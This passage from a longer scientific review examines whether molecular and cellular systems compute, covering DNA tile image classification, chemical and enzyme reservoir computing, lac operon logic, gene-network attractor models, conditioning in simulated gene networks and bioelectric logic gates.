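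The flags also showed that the shapes compete. Raising some tile concentrations usually slowed the two unintended shapes, even though no tile started out scarcer. The shape that starts first uses up tiles that the others need, so a small head start becomes a large difference in the final amounts. Cherry and Qian needed annihilator molecules for this winner-take-all effect, but here it results from the shapes sharing tiles.

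Each of the 18 images had 30 × 30 pixels in ten shades of grey. Images were classed by the first letter of their names, not by their appearance, so the H class contained portraits of the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin and of Hopfield, a horse, hazelnuts, a handwritten 3 (*három* in Hungarian) and the letter H. Concentrations ranged from about 17 nM for a black pixel to 450 nM for a white one. After the 150-hour cooling from 48 to 45 °C, the researchers counted shapes under an atomic force microscope without knowing which image each sample came from. The correct shape was the most common in every case, and for 13 images it made up more than 80 per cent of the shapes counted.

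They also tried 18 images that had played no part in the design:

| Test images | Number tried | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Images with random speckles | 6 | 6 |
| Partly covered images | 6 | 5 |
| New handwritten 3s | 6 | 3 |

Speckles do little harm because a few seeds decide the outcome, and randomly changed pixels rarely spoil all of them. The handwriting result is much weaker. With three classes, guessing would get two of six right on average, and three or more right about one time in three. Seven of the 18 test samples had no microscope counts, so at least three of the 14 successes rest on the dyes alone.

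### What the computer did and what the tiles did

An electronic computer matched pixels to tiles. It began with a random assignment, tried random changes, and kept those that made a simulation of nucleation favour the right shape for each image. The same assignment had to work for all 18 images. For example, the tile for a light pixel in a portrait of Hopfield should sit beside the tiles for the portrait's other light pixels in shape H, but the same tile might also represent a light pixel in a picture of an anchovy, which should favour shape A.

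This search could succeed even with arbitrary classes. There are about 17 million ways to sort 18 images into three classes of six, and more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to assign 900 pixels to 917 tiles. Sorting the training images correctly therefore shows that the tile system is flexible, but not that it detects similarities between images. Simulations suggest that selectivity falls as the number of images rises.

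Still, the comparison between H, A and M happens in the tube, and anyone can read the answer by looking at the shapes. The assignment is the same for every image and only changes which tile stands for which pixel, so the class is no easier to read from the list of 917 concentrations than from the 900 pixels. A computer found the rule that the tiles apply. Even if finding it was the hard part, the tiles still compute, just as a chip does when it runs a neural network whose weights were set by a computer.

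It is harder to say whether this computation uses neuron-like units. No single molecule acts as a neuron, but in their supplementary discussion Evans and colleagues show that a tile attaches favourably to a growing shape exactly when its bonds outweigh the free-energy penalty of joining, which is the same condition under which a Hopfield unit switches on. No separate molecule adds up the bond strengths, because the bonds all act on the tile together. Unlike a Hopfield unit, a tile can join only at the edge of the shape.

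A threshold can also be found in nucleation. The concentration of a tile is 16.67 × 27^p nM, where p is the brightness of its pixel from 0 to 1. The rate at which nine particular tiles form a seed depends on the product of their concentrations, and therefore on the sum of the nine brightnesses. Each possible seed sums its pixels, each shape sums over its possible seeds, and the shape with the largest total wins the competition. Mathematically, this is a two-layer network. But its first-layer units are overlapping places where a seed might form, and each tile belongs to many of them, so even if these units count as parts, no one could take them out of the tube.

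Because concentrations multiply, this kind of system can in principle do things that a single threshold unit cannot. Suppose one tile is abundant when bit x is 1 and another when x is 0, and the same goes for bit y. In shape H, the tile for x = 1 sits beside the tile for y = 0, and the tile for x = 0 beside the tile for y = 1. In shape A, the tiles for equal bits sit together. If abundant tiles have a concentration of 10, scarce ones have a concentration of 1, and a seed has two tiles, the rates are:

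| Bits | Rate for H | Rate for A | Faster shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y differ | 10×10 + 1×1 = 101 | 10×1 + 1×10 = 20 | H |
| x and y are equal | 10×1 + 1×10 = 20 | 10×10 + 1×1 = 101 | A |

Shape H wins exactly when x XOR y is 1. Evans and colleagues did not build this gate, and real seeds have more than two tiles, but the arithmetic shows that competing seeds can in principle compute XOR, which a single threshold unit cannot.

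In practice the advantage may be small. Evans and colleagues simulated a tile system with ten shapes, one for each handwritten digit. The version that would be easiest to make from DNA got 13.9 per cent of 10,000 test digits wrong, and the most accurate version got 9.8 per cent. In a 1998 comparison, a neural network with one layer had an error rate of 12.0 per cent, and a network with two layers had an error rate of 4.7 per cent.

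The closest parallel in the brain may be place cells, which Evans and colleagues discuss alongside Hopfield's model. Place cells are neurons in the rat hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a certain spot. In another maze, the same cells fire at different, apparently unrelated spots. The cells active at any moment have neighbouring spots in the maze the rat is in but scattered spots in other mazes, so their activity shows which maze it is. The tile mixture identifies a shape in the same way, by whether the abundant tiles are neighbours in it.

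### Training only the readout

Evans and colleagues had fixed their tiles before they chose the images, and they compare this with reservoir computing. In reservoir computing, inputs are fed into a fixed complex system, called the reservoir, and only a weighted sum of its measured responses is trained. Almost any system with rich enough responses can serve as the reservoir, and an early example used waves on water. In the tile experiment, training instead changed how the inputs entered the system and left the output alone.

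A weighted sum of the inputs cannot compute some functions, such as XOR, so the reservoir has to supply nonlinear terms. If x and y are bits and some part of the reservoir happens to respond in proportion to their product xy, the readout can combine that response with x and y to compute XOR, which equals x + y − 2xy. If every response were a weighted sum of the inputs, the reservoir would add nothing to what the readout could compute from the inputs directly, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

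Baltussen, de Jong and colleagues, in *Chemical reservoir computation in a self-organizing reaction network* (2024), used the formose reaction as a reservoir. In this reaction, formaldehyde, which has one carbon atom per molecule, combines into larger and larger sugars. The products react with one another and with the starting materials, so a few simple ingredients soon become a mixture of many compounds. Chemists have known the reaction since the nineteenth century and, unlike all the DNA systems described so far, it was not designed to compute.

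The reaction ran in a stirred tank of less than half a millilitre. Pumps fed in formaldehyde, a simple sugar called dihydroxyacetone, sodium hydroxide and calcium chloride, and fresh solution replaced the contents about every two minutes. For the logic tasks, Baltussen and colleagues varied only formaldehyde (10 to 150 mM) and sodium hydroxide (10 to 50 mM). They tried 132 combinations, giving each one 30 minutes to settle. A mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by mass, then recorded the strength of 106 signals from the mixture.

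A computer multiplied each signal by a weight, added the results and compared the sum with a threshold. It set the weights for XOR using combinations whose correct answers were already known, with 1 meaning that exactly one of the two concentrations was high. The same measurements were used for every task, so changing from XOR to AND required changing only the weights. The mixture performed all the two-input logic gates and harder tasks, such as separating the points inside a circle from those outside it.

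### How much the formose mixture contributes

Since 106 weights can fit almost any set of labels for 106 or fewer points, a good fit to the training points would mean little. Baltussen and colleagues therefore left out five points, trained on the other 127, and predicted the five. They did this 520 times with different groups. The predictions show that the weights work for new inputs, although these always came from the same range as the training inputs.

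To check whether the readout alone could produce the answer, they also applied the same kind of trained readout directly to the two input concentrations, without the reaction. A weighted sum of the inputs is enough for AND and OR, so the reaction adds little. XOR needs more than a weighted sum, so the nonlinear part of the answer must come from the chemistry.

Many systems with enough varied, nonlinear responses would probably do the same job as the formose mixture. An extreme learning machine, one of the standard programs used for comparison, passes the inputs through a fixed random layer of artificial neurons and trains only the readout. The mixture did about as well as this program on XOR and most of the other nonlinear tasks, and clearly worse only on the circle.

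There is a good objection to calling the formose mixture itself a computer. The tile mixture gives its answer as a shape, but the formose mixture gives 106 numbers, none of which has to be the answer to anything. Even after training, a separate computer has to apply the weights to those numbers for every new input. The whole apparatus of reactor, mass spectrometer and weights computes XOR. The reaction is an essential part of that computation, but which gate it helps compute depends entirely on the weights.

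Baltussen and colleagues made a first attempt to perform the readout chemically. They added reagents that change colour when they react with sugars, and the final colour depended on the ingredients in the tank. Each reagent responds more strongly to some compounds than to others, so its chemistry sets the weights. But these weights are fixed, and choosing among a few reagents is much more limited than training. Baltussen and colleagues describe building a chemical readout that learns by itself as a key challenge.

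The reaction also has a short memory, which logic gates do not need. In one experiment, the flow of dihydroxyacetone changed randomly every minute, and a computer spent 30 minutes learning how to weight the reaction's signals to match a simulation of metabolism in the bacterium *E. coli*, with 87 substances and 92 reactions. For the next hour, the weighted signals closely followed most of the simulated substances. They did not follow substances that build up or break down very slowly, because the formose reaction has no processes that slow.

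In another experiment, three inputs followed the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions are hard to predict because tiny differences grow quickly. The readout predicted the flows of dihydroxyacetone and sodium hydroxide two minutes ahead for several hours, but was less accurate for formaldehyde. Some compounds in the tank carried information about inputs from several minutes earlier, even though the contents were constantly replaced. Baltussen and colleagues list this fading memory among the properties a reservoir needs, along with many internal variables, nonlinear interactions, and responses that differ for different inputs but stay similar for similar ones.

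### Enzymes that compete

The formose reaction needs harsh conditions that would damage most biological molecules. *A recursive enzymatic competition network capable of multitask molecular information processing* (Ghosh, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reservoir that works in milder conditions, built from seven enzymes and seven peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Six of the enzymes are proteases, which cut peptides at particular places, and the seventh removes phosphate groups. Each peptide has several places where different enzymes can cut it, and the pieces may be cut again. The peptides therefore compete for the enzymes, and some occupy an enzyme for a long time before it finishes cutting them.

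The researchers fixed the enzymes to gel beads inside a small reactor and varied the peptides flowing through it. They recorded 103 signals from the fragments and trained a readout in the same way as for formose. With two groups of peptides as inputs, the network performed XOR and, in separate tasks, separated a circle and an hourglass shape from their surroundings. It also did these tasks with temperature and acidity as inputs, since both change how fast each enzyme works.

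Each of these experiments had about 60 input combinations and more weights than that, so the weights could fit the training points perfectly even if the signals were noise. Only predictions for points left out of training count as evidence, and Ghosh and colleagues again left out five points at a time. They also repeated the tasks with three and five enzymes, and both smaller networks failed. This is stronger evidence that the chemistry mattered than a good score alone, because the readout was the same kind of weighted sum and only the reactions had changed.

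The same network could estimate temperature between 25 and 55 °C to within about 1.3 degrees. With a dye that makes the solution more acidic under blue light, it could also distinguish slow flashes from fast ones when the average amount of light was the same. Ghosh and colleagues judge it somewhat less capable overall than the formose mixture.

They suggest that a biochemical circuit could one day replace the mass spectrometer and the trained regression. They name the metabolic perceptron as one candidate, a kind of threshold unit that other researchers have already built in living cells. This replacement would make the whole system chemical, but it would also add a neuron-like unit, which the reservoir lacks.

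## Logic and memory in gene regulation

Experimenters chose the inputs and trained the readouts for the formose and enzyme mixtures, whereas the chemical circuits in living cells evolved. The best studied of these circuits control genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA and then usually makes a protein from the RNA. The copying enzyme, RNA polymerase, starts at a stretch of DNA called the promoter. Proteins called transcription factors bind nearby and either help the polymerase bind (activators) or hinder it (repressors). Genes also encode the transcription factors, so genes can switch one another on and off. Genes linked in this way form a gene regulatory network.

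### A gene with two inputs

The bacterium *E. coli* digests the sugar lactose using a group of neighbouring genes called the lac operon. A repressor, LacI, blocks these genes until a molecule made from lactose binds to it and loosens its grip on the DNA. In the laboratory, the chemical IPTG has the same effect. An activator, CRP, helps RNA polymerase transcribe the genes, but only when it is bound to cAMP, a small molecule the cell makes when glucose is scarce. Textbooks therefore describe the operon as an AND gate that should be fully on only when lactose is present and glucose is not.

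In 2003, Setty, Mayo and colleagues, in *Detailed map of a cis-regulatory input function*, tested this in living bacteria with about a hundred combinations of IPTG and cAMP. They found four levels of activity, not two. Mayo, Setty and colleagues (2006), in *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene*, then measured the normal operon alongside mutants with a few changed letters of DNA. Each column below is scaled to its own highest level:

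| cAMP added | IPTG added | Normal operon | An AND-like mutant | An OR-like mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| yes | no | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| no | yes | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The normal operon's logic gate depends on how much activity counts as "on". If the threshold is half of full activity, the operon computes AND. At a fifth, it is on exactly when IPTG is present, and at a tenth, it computes OR. The relevant threshold is the level at which the enzymes start to affect the bacterium.

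Part of this blurring came from the method. Kuhlman, Zhang and colleagues, in *Quantitative Characterization of Combinatorial Transcriptional Control of the Lactose Operon*, pointed out that the bacteria were making some cAMP of their own even in the rows where none was added. Adding cAMP raised the operon's activity only about threefold in ordinary cells, but about a hundredfold in cells that lacked the gene for making it. The effect of IPTG also grew, from about 250-fold without cAMP to more than 1,500-fold with it. On these figures, either signal alone gives about 1 per cent of full activity or less, which is close to a clean AND. Ordinary bacteria make cAMP even when glucose is present, so the gate they use is less sharp than the one their DNA could provide.

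Mayo and colleagues made 62 mutants of the lac operon, of which 25 gave a measurable signal and 12 were distinct. All 12 resembled AND, OR, something in between, or a switch controlled mostly by one input. According to their mathematical model, changes to the existing binding sites can produce only six of the sixteen possible two-input truth tables, and NAND and XOR are not among them. In the same model, small mutations easily change the normal operon's behaviour, but a pure AND gate would be more stable. They infer that natural selection must keep removing the mutants. This is useful evidence for anyone who thinks that a system computes only if computing is its function, although it comes from a model, not from observed evolution. *Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates* reports that the logic also varies substantially among 21 strains collected from the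 wild.

### From binding to logic

The chemistry of binding explains how the same parts can give AND or OR. Suppose two activators, A and B, each have a binding site beside a gene. Let a be the concentration of A divided by the concentration at which A would occupy its site half the time, and define b in the same way for B. The DNA can be in four states, and each has a relative weight:

- both sites empty: 1
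- only A bound: a
- only B bound: b
- both bound: ωab

The factor ω is 1 if the proteins ignore each other and larger if they touch and hold each other in place. The probability of a state is its weight divided by the total. If the gene is on whenever at least one activator is bound, the probability that it is on is

P = (a + b + ωab) / (1 + a + b + ωab).

Buchler, Gerland and Hwa, in *The style of genetic computing*, use these binding weights in a fuller model that also includes the polymerase. The simple formula already shows the main effect:

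| Activators present | ω = 1000; a, b = 0.1 if present, 0.001 if absent | ω = 20; a, b = 0.2 if present, 0.002 if absent | ω = 1; a, b = 10 if present, 0.01 if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| one | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
| both | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

If the binding sites are weak and the two proteins attract each other strongly, neither protein stays on the DNA for long alone, but together they do, so the gene is close to an AND gate. If the sites are strong and the proteins don't attract each other, either protein is enough to turn on the gene, which makes it an OR gate. Mutations that change how well each site matches its protein can therefore turn one gate into the other.

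The middle column is more realistic than the first. Buchler and colleagues take ω to be about 20 for two transcription factors that touch weakly, with a plausible range of 10 to 100. With ω at 20, the equations for their AND gate give a polymerase bound 3 per cent of the time with neither activator, 13 per cent with one and 41 per cent with both. They count anything above 40 per cent as on, so an AND gate that relies on one weak contact between two proteins works, but it does not separate on from off sharply.

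Each binding site also behaves like a noisy threshold unit. The odds that A is bound (the chance that it is bound divided by the chance that it is not) are a if B is absent from its site and ωa if B is there. A bound neighbour therefore adds a fixed amount, log ω, to the log of the odds, which is a weighted sum. In the first column of the table, a neighbour raises A's chance of being bound from 9 to 99 per cent. Buchler and colleagues therefore describe a gene's control region as a Boltzmann machine, which is a Hopfield network whose units switch at random, with probabilities set by their weighted sums. It differs from the usual kind in that evolution can finely adjust the thresholds, which are the strengths of the binding sites, but the connections can take only a few values, depending on whether two proteins block, attract or have no effect on each other.

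### More than a threshold unit

A single gene can compute XOR, turning on when exactly one of two proteins is present, which no single threshold unit can do. In one of Buchler and colleagues' designs, the gene has two promoters. Protein A activates the first and blocks the second, while protein B blocks the first and activates the second. With their numbers, at least one promoter has a polymerase on it 10 per cent of the time with neither protein present, 41 per cent with one and 11 per cent with both. They also give a single-promoter design that performs about as well.

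In principle, a control region can carry out any truth table as an OR of several ANDs, as described earlier for logic gates. Each AND is a cluster of neighbouring binding sites, and any complete cluster can recruit the polymerase. Making a protein takes a large part of a bacterium's generation time, so a long chain of genes would be slow. A cell can reduce this delay by combining several steps in one gene, rather than using many layers of simple gates as a computer chip does.

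These designs are theoretical, and Buchler and colleagues say that most known examples in bacteria are much simpler. One reason is that a short promoter has room for only a few repressors. Proteins that act from a distance by bending the DNA into a loop would solve this, but if many genes used the same ones, those at one gene would interfere with neighbouring genes. Animals and plants have more space between genes and insulating stretches of DNA, so they may use more complex logic. Buchler and colleagues mention the fruit fly gene *even-skipped*, which is active in seven stripes of the embryo and is controlled by five separate clusters of sites. Such clusters correspond to the ANDs in the scheme.

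### Two models of whole networks

Stuart Kauffman proposed a simple model of a whole gene network in 1969. Each gene is on or off, and at every step a fixed truth table sets its next state from the current states of a few other genes. Suppose two genes, A and B, are each on if the other was off at the previous step, and off if it was on. If only one gene is on, it stays on and the other stays off. This gives the network two attractors, which are states or cycles that it settles into. If both genes start in the same state, they switch on and off together forever. This cycle is a third attractor, but it exists only because the model updates both genes at exactly the same moment, which real cells don't do.

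Kauffman simulated large gene networks wired at random. A network of 1,000 genes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible states, but when each gene had two inputs, the networks soon settled into one of a small number of short cycles, called attractors. Order could therefore arise without natural selection arranging every connection. He suggested that each cycle was a type of cell, and that the number of types in an organism grew roughly with the square root of its number of genes. Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein refuted the square-root law in 2003 by proving that the number of attractors in such networks grows faster than any power of the number of genes. Earlier simulations had missed most attractors because many can be reached from only a tiny fraction of the possible states.

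Eric Mjolsness, David Sharp and John Reinitz replaced on/off genes with continuous protein levels in *A connectionist model of development* (1991). They had in mind the early fruit fly embryo, in which many nuclei share one fluid and proteins can drift from one nucleus to the next. In simplified notation, the level vᵢ of protein i near one nucleus changes at the rate

dvᵢ/dt = Rᵢ g(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼvⱼ + hᵢ) + Dᵢ(vᵢ⁻ + vᵢ⁺ − 2vᵢ) − λᵢvᵢ.

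The first term is the protein's production, the middle one is its exchange with the two neighbouring nuclei, where its levels are vᵢ⁻ and vᵢ⁺, and the last is its breakdown. Each Tᵢⱼ is a weight, positive if protein j activates gene i and negative if it represses it, and hᵢ sets the threshold. The function g rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so production rises towards a maximum, Rᵢ, as the weighted sum increases. Each gene therefore acts as a threshold unit that switches on gradually. *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks (2025)* argues that gene networks are in some ways better examples of artificial neural networks than the networks of real neurons that inspired them.

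The resemblance is partly the modeller's choice. In this equation protein j always pushes gene i in the same direction, so a single gene cannot compute XOR. Buchler and colleagues' model allows a protein to activate a gene in one context and repress it in another, as happens in cells. Fitting measured protein levels with a network of weighted sums does not show that each gene adds up its inputs.

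### Cell types as attractors

A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body have nearly the same DNA but use different genes, and both usually keep their identity when they divide or after a small disturbance. Kauffman proposed that each cell type is an attractor of one shared network. Experiments have measured this kind of memory in a smaller system, the lac operon. The operon includes a gene for a pump that brings lactose into the cell, so a bacterium with the operon on takes up more of the substance that keeps it on. In 1957, Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner found that at intermediate levels of an inducer (a chemical that, like IPTG, turns the operon on), bacteria that were already on stayed on, those that were off stayed off, and their descendants inherited the difference. Kuhlman and colleagues found that deleting the pump made the response to IPTG less abrupt, lowering its Hill coefficient,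 a measure of steepness, from 4.5 to 2.6.

The evidence for whole cell types is less direct. Sui Huang and colleagues reported in 2005 that either of two chemicals turned human blood-forming cells into neutrophils, a kind of white blood cell. The activity of thousands of genes followed different paths at first and then converged, as expected if both paths lead into the same basin. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory showed in 2006 that adding four transcription factors could turn mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. This fits the idea that a strong enough push can move a cell into another basin.

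Some theorists model cell types as the stored patterns of a Hopfield network in which each unit is a gene. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews this work. Hopfield's original rule for the weights works badly when patterns resemble one another, and cell types share many active genes. Modellers therefore use a modified rule that corrects for the overlaps. The networks also have unintended attractors that mix several stored patterns, and some modellers have compared these with cells that get stuck partway through reprogramming. But modellers choose the weights to make the measured cell types attractors, so the model is no evidence that those cell types are attractors in the body. Correct predictions about cells that weren't used to set the weights are better evidence.

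"Cell types are attractors" is a well-supported description of stability in some cells, but the network of transcription factors is probably only part of what makes them stable. Cells also attach chemical marks to their DNA and pack some of it tightly, which can keep genes off without any continuing activity in the network. Many cells need signals from their neighbours to keep their identity and lose it in a dish, so the attractor may belong to the tissue as much as to the cell. A model of development also has to explain movement as well as stability, because cells in an embryo pass through a series of stages in a regular order, whereas a system in an attractor stays there until something pushes it out.

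### Putting cells to work

Engineers have also built neuron-like units out of genes, such as the "perceptgene" that Rizik, Danial and colleagues made in *E. coli* (*Synthetic neuromorphic computing in living cells*, 2022). It raises each input concentration to a power and multiplies the results, so the combined signal is proportional to x₁^n₁ × x₂^n₂. The logarithm of this is n₁ log x₁ + n₂ log x₂, a weighted sum in which the powers are the weights. If both powers are ½, inputs of 1 and 100 give 10, which is their average on a logarithmic scale. By changing the parts, Rizik and colleagues obtained circuits for the minimum, the maximum and the average of two inputs. They also combined such units into multilayer circuits, including one that converted a graded signal into on/off bits, and made a circuit that a small molecule could switch between OR and AND. They tested all these circuits in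 living cells. Because the circuits were designed to resemble neurons, as some DNA networks were, they can't show whether computation needs neuron-like units.

Cells may also be able to change what a network computes by changing only the amounts of its proteins. Many signalling proteins work in pairs and can pair with several partners, so the amount of each pair depends on the amounts of all the proteins. Parres-Gold, Levine and colleagues (2025) simulated such networks in *Contextual computation by competitive protein dimerization networks*. They found that networks of only three to six proteins could compute a wide range of functions, and that the same network computed different functions when its protein amounts changed. In principle, different cell types could use the same proteins to compute different functions, and a designer could train such a network by adjusting protein amounts,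 much as Cherry and Qian adjusted their weight molecules.

In *Bacterial Gene Regulatory Neural Network as a Biocomputing Library of Mathematical Solvers*, Ratwatte, Somathilaka and colleagues (2025) searched the genes that *E. coli* already has for ones whose activity matched the answers to mathematical problems. They assigned the numbers 1 to 7 to seven mixtures of nutrients and other chemicals, grew bacteria in each, and measured gene activity after 6, 30 and 70 hours. To identify prime numbers, for example, a gene's activity had to be above its average in conditions 2, 3, 5 and 7 and below it in 1, 4 and 6. Another gene's activity rose from condition to condition roughly as the Fibonacci numbers do.

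This does not show that the bacteria recognise primes. There are 128 ways to label seven conditions as on or off, and *E. coli* has about 4,300 genes. If their responses were spread evenly over the 128 patterns, about 34 genes would match any given pattern by coincidence. Ratwatte and colleagues required the match in two repeats of the experiment, which removes random noise but not coincidence, since a gene that really responds to certain nutrients will do so both times. They chose the output genes after seeing the measurements and did not test the rule on an eighth condition standing for 8. The work therefore fails two of the tests for a claimed computation. Gene activity was measured in cells, but the circuits' resistance to disturbance was tested in a mathematical model. The results do show that natural genes respond in varied ways, which a trained readout could use, as one did with the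 formose mixture.

### Conditioning without adjustable connections

In Pavlov's experiments, a dog that repeatedly heard a sound before getting food began to salivate at the sound alone. Neuroscientists usually explain such learning by changes in the strength of connections between neurons. A gene network can do something similar with connections that never change. Suppose a stimulus S always turns on a response R, while a neutral signal N does so only if a third gene, L, is on. L switches on when S and N occur together, and then keeps itself on:

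| Step | S | N | L afterwards | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral signal alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulus alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Training with both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral signal alone again | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Training gives the neutral signal an effect it lacked before by moving the network from one attractor to another, without changing the wiring. L and R are both threshold units, with a weight of 2 on one input, a weight of 1 on each of the other two, and a threshold of 2.

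In 2021, Surama Biswas, Michael Levin and colleagues looked for this kind of memory in published models of real networks in which genes are either on or off. Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, extended the search to 35 models in which molecule levels vary continuously, including networks of signalling proteins as well as genes. In each model, they tried every way of assigning the roles of stimulus, neutral signal and response to the molecules, and kept the combinations in which the stimulus produced a response and the neutral signal did not. They then gave a training stimulus, usually by raising a molecule to 100 times its normal level, and tested for a lasting change.

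Of the 35 models, 31 had at least one kind of memory, and three of the other four had fewer than four molecules. Biswas and colleagues also generated 500 random networks with similar size and connectivity, and most kinds of memory were rarer in them. Random noise during the simulation did little harm to these memories and sometimes increased their number. In 30 models, a strong stimulus alone left a lasting change, but 12 of them lost more than half of these memories when tested much later. Models trained on one association and then another lost both in every case. When trained on both at once, about half of the random networks kept both, but only two of the biological models did.

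Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, found that causal emergence rose after conditioning in simulated networks. Causal emergence measures how much information the whole system provides about its own future beyond what its separate parts provide. The result is not direct evidence about experience or intention.

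All of these conditioning results come from simulations. The equations are often simplified summaries of what biologists knew about particular pathways, and a level 100 times normal may be impossible or lethal in a cell. The models are still useful because each one predicts which pair of molecules an experimenter should apply together and which response to measure afterwards.

### Have single cells learned?

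Experiments on whole cells are older than the models and harder to interpret. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire baited with bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats them. Afterwards the cells gathered on a clean wire much more than untrained cells did. Donald Jensen objected that the bait had left bacteria in the water and that the cells were simply staying near food. Most researchers accepted this, and the work was largely forgotten. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, argue that Gelber's work was dismissed too quickly and that she had already done experiments that answered some of the objections, and they call for new ones. Whether a single cell can associate two stimuli will remain an open question until other laboratories repeat the result with modern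 controls.

The evidence for simpler kinds of learning is stronger. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, contracts when tapped but responds less and less as the taps are repeated. Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues reported in 2024 that human cells from outside the nervous system respond more strongly and for longer to four short, spaced pulses of a chemical than to one long pulse. Animals similarly remember better when practice is spread out. The cells carried an added gene that made them glow when a pathway involved in memory was active. The experiment therefore measured the pathway's response, not the cells' behaviour, and it did not require any cell to connect one event with another.

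*Structural determinants of soft memory* cites *E. coli* as a case of "temporal associative learning" because the bacterium connects stimuli that tend to occur in a certain order, such as a rise in temperature and what follows it. Ilias Tagkopoulos, Yir-Chung Liu and Saeed Tavazoie described this in 2008. When the bacteria enter an animal's gut, they first become warmer and then run short of oxygen. The three researchers found that warming living cells changes the activity of many genes in the way that a shortage of oxygen does. When they grew bacteria in conditions where warmth came before more oxygen instead of less, much of this link disappeared within about 100 generations. The response does anticipate a change in the environment, but no individual bacterium learned the connection. Mutation and selection built it into the genes over many generations and then removed much of it.

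## Logic and pattern detection in tissue without neurons

A gene network works mostly inside one cell, but cells in a tissue also have to coordinate with one another. One way they do this is through electrical signals, which other cells use as well as neurons.

### Voltage in ordinary cells

Almost every living cell keeps a voltage across its membrane. Pumps push sodium ions out and potassium ions in, and ion channels, proteins with a pore for particular ions, let some leak back. At rest, potassium usually leaks out faster than sodium leaks in, so the inside is negative. The inside becomes less negative, or depolarised, if more sodium enters, and more negative, or hyperpolarised, if more potassium leaves. Neurons use the same kinds of pumps and channels to fire spikes, but in a skin or gut cell the voltage usually changes slowly.

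Gap junctions pass these changes from cell to cell. According to *Local accumulation time for diffusion in cells with gap junction coupling* (2022), a gap junction forms when two half-channels, one from each cell, join end to end, and most animal organs contain them. Molecules flow through it from the cell with the higher concentration to the cell with the lower one, at a rate proportional to the difference. Ions carry voltage changes across in the same way. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* adds that some gap junctions respond to voltage, so one signal can control the flow of another, as in a transistor.

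These voltages affect how bodies form. *Bioelectric state transitions enable de novo feather bud formation in developing skin* (2026) reports that changing the electrical state of a patch of normally bare skin made it grow feather buds. Elias Barriga's group found that a natural electric current in embryos can guide migrating cells (TU Dresden, 2025). In these cases, voltage acts as a switch or a guide, whereas logic would require a tissue to combine several signals.

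### Repairing a shape

Animals that regrow lost parts seem to need something more like pattern recognition. A flatworm cut in half grows a new tail on the front piece and a new head on the back piece. The cells on the two sides of the cut were neighbours before it, so their position alone does not explain why they build different parts. Repair also has to stop at the right time. Manicka and Levin cite an experiment on tadpoles with scrambled faces, in which the misplaced parts moved until the face was roughly normal and then stopped. They infer that tissue in some way measures the difference between its present shape and the correct one, and acts to reduce it.

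A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point, but a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom without comparing its position with anything. The correct shape could similarly be an attractor, a state in which all the signals for growth and movement balance. In either case, the cells must respond differently to correct and incorrect arrangements that are much larger than a single cell. Manicka and Levin asked whether ordinary bioelectric parts could do this.

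### The simulated network

Their model, the BioElectric Network or BEN, simplifies a more detailed tissue simulator from the same laboratory. Each cell contains sodium, potassium and chloride ions, a pump, and separate channels for sodium and potassium. It also contains an uncharged signalling molecule, which could represent many kinds of messenger. Gap junctions join some of the cells. Voltage and the signalling molecule affect each other in a loop:

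1. A high level of the signalling molecule changes the ion channels so that the cell depolarises, and a low level makes it hyperpolarise.
2. A more positive voltage opens the cell's gap junctions, and a more negative one closes them.
3. The gap junctions control how many ions and how much of the signalling molecule pass between neighbours, which changes the levels in step 1.

Every gap junction has a weight and every cell has a bias, and these are the quantities that training adjusts. In simplified form, the level c of the signalling molecule in cell i changes at the rate

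dcᵢ/dt = R(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ D(cⱼ − cᵢ) − bᵢ).

D and R are S-shaped functions that level off for large inputs. D acts on the difference between the cell and each neighbour j. The weight of the junction between them is wᵢⱼ, and bᵢ is the bias. The level rises if the weighted sum is above the bias and falls if it is below. The weight also sets how strongly voltage affects the junction.

This closely resembles a threshold unit, but a BEN cell responds to differences between itself and its neighbours, whereas a neuron responds to the strength of its inputs. A neighbour with a high level therefore sends nothing to a cell whose own level is equally high. Manicka and Levin say this is partly why BEN cells tend to be slower than neurons, since diffusion is slower than a directed current.

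### AND and XOR in five cells

The smallest gates have two input cells, one output cell and two cells in between. An input of about −80 millivolts (mV) stands for 0, and one of about +80 mV stands for 1. All the other cells start at 0 mV, and the simulation runs until the output settles.

Manicka and Levin found suitable weights and biases with backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust an artificial neural network's weights after an error. Each training run made about 600,000 rounds of small adjustments from a random start. During training, they switched the inputs at random without resetting the other cells, so the network had to produce the right output regardless of what it had just computed.

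They trained 100 networks to compute AND. Of these, 33 came within 1 mV of the required output, and seven came within 0.3 mV. XOR was harder, and only one of 50 networks came within 1 mV. This is expected because one threshold unit can compute AND but not XOR, so the cells between the inputs and the output have to contribute more.

These counts probably understate how many networks worked. The two output values are 160 mV apart, so a network that got one row of the truth table completely wrong would have an average error of about 40 mV. A network with an average error of 5 mV could still be a usable gate.

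The five-cell gates pass the tests for computation, as far as a simulation can show. The voltages for 0 and 1 are fixed before training, the output is the voltage of a single cell, and the best networks give the right answer for all four rows of the truth table when these are presented in random order.

### A gate that keeps its inputs

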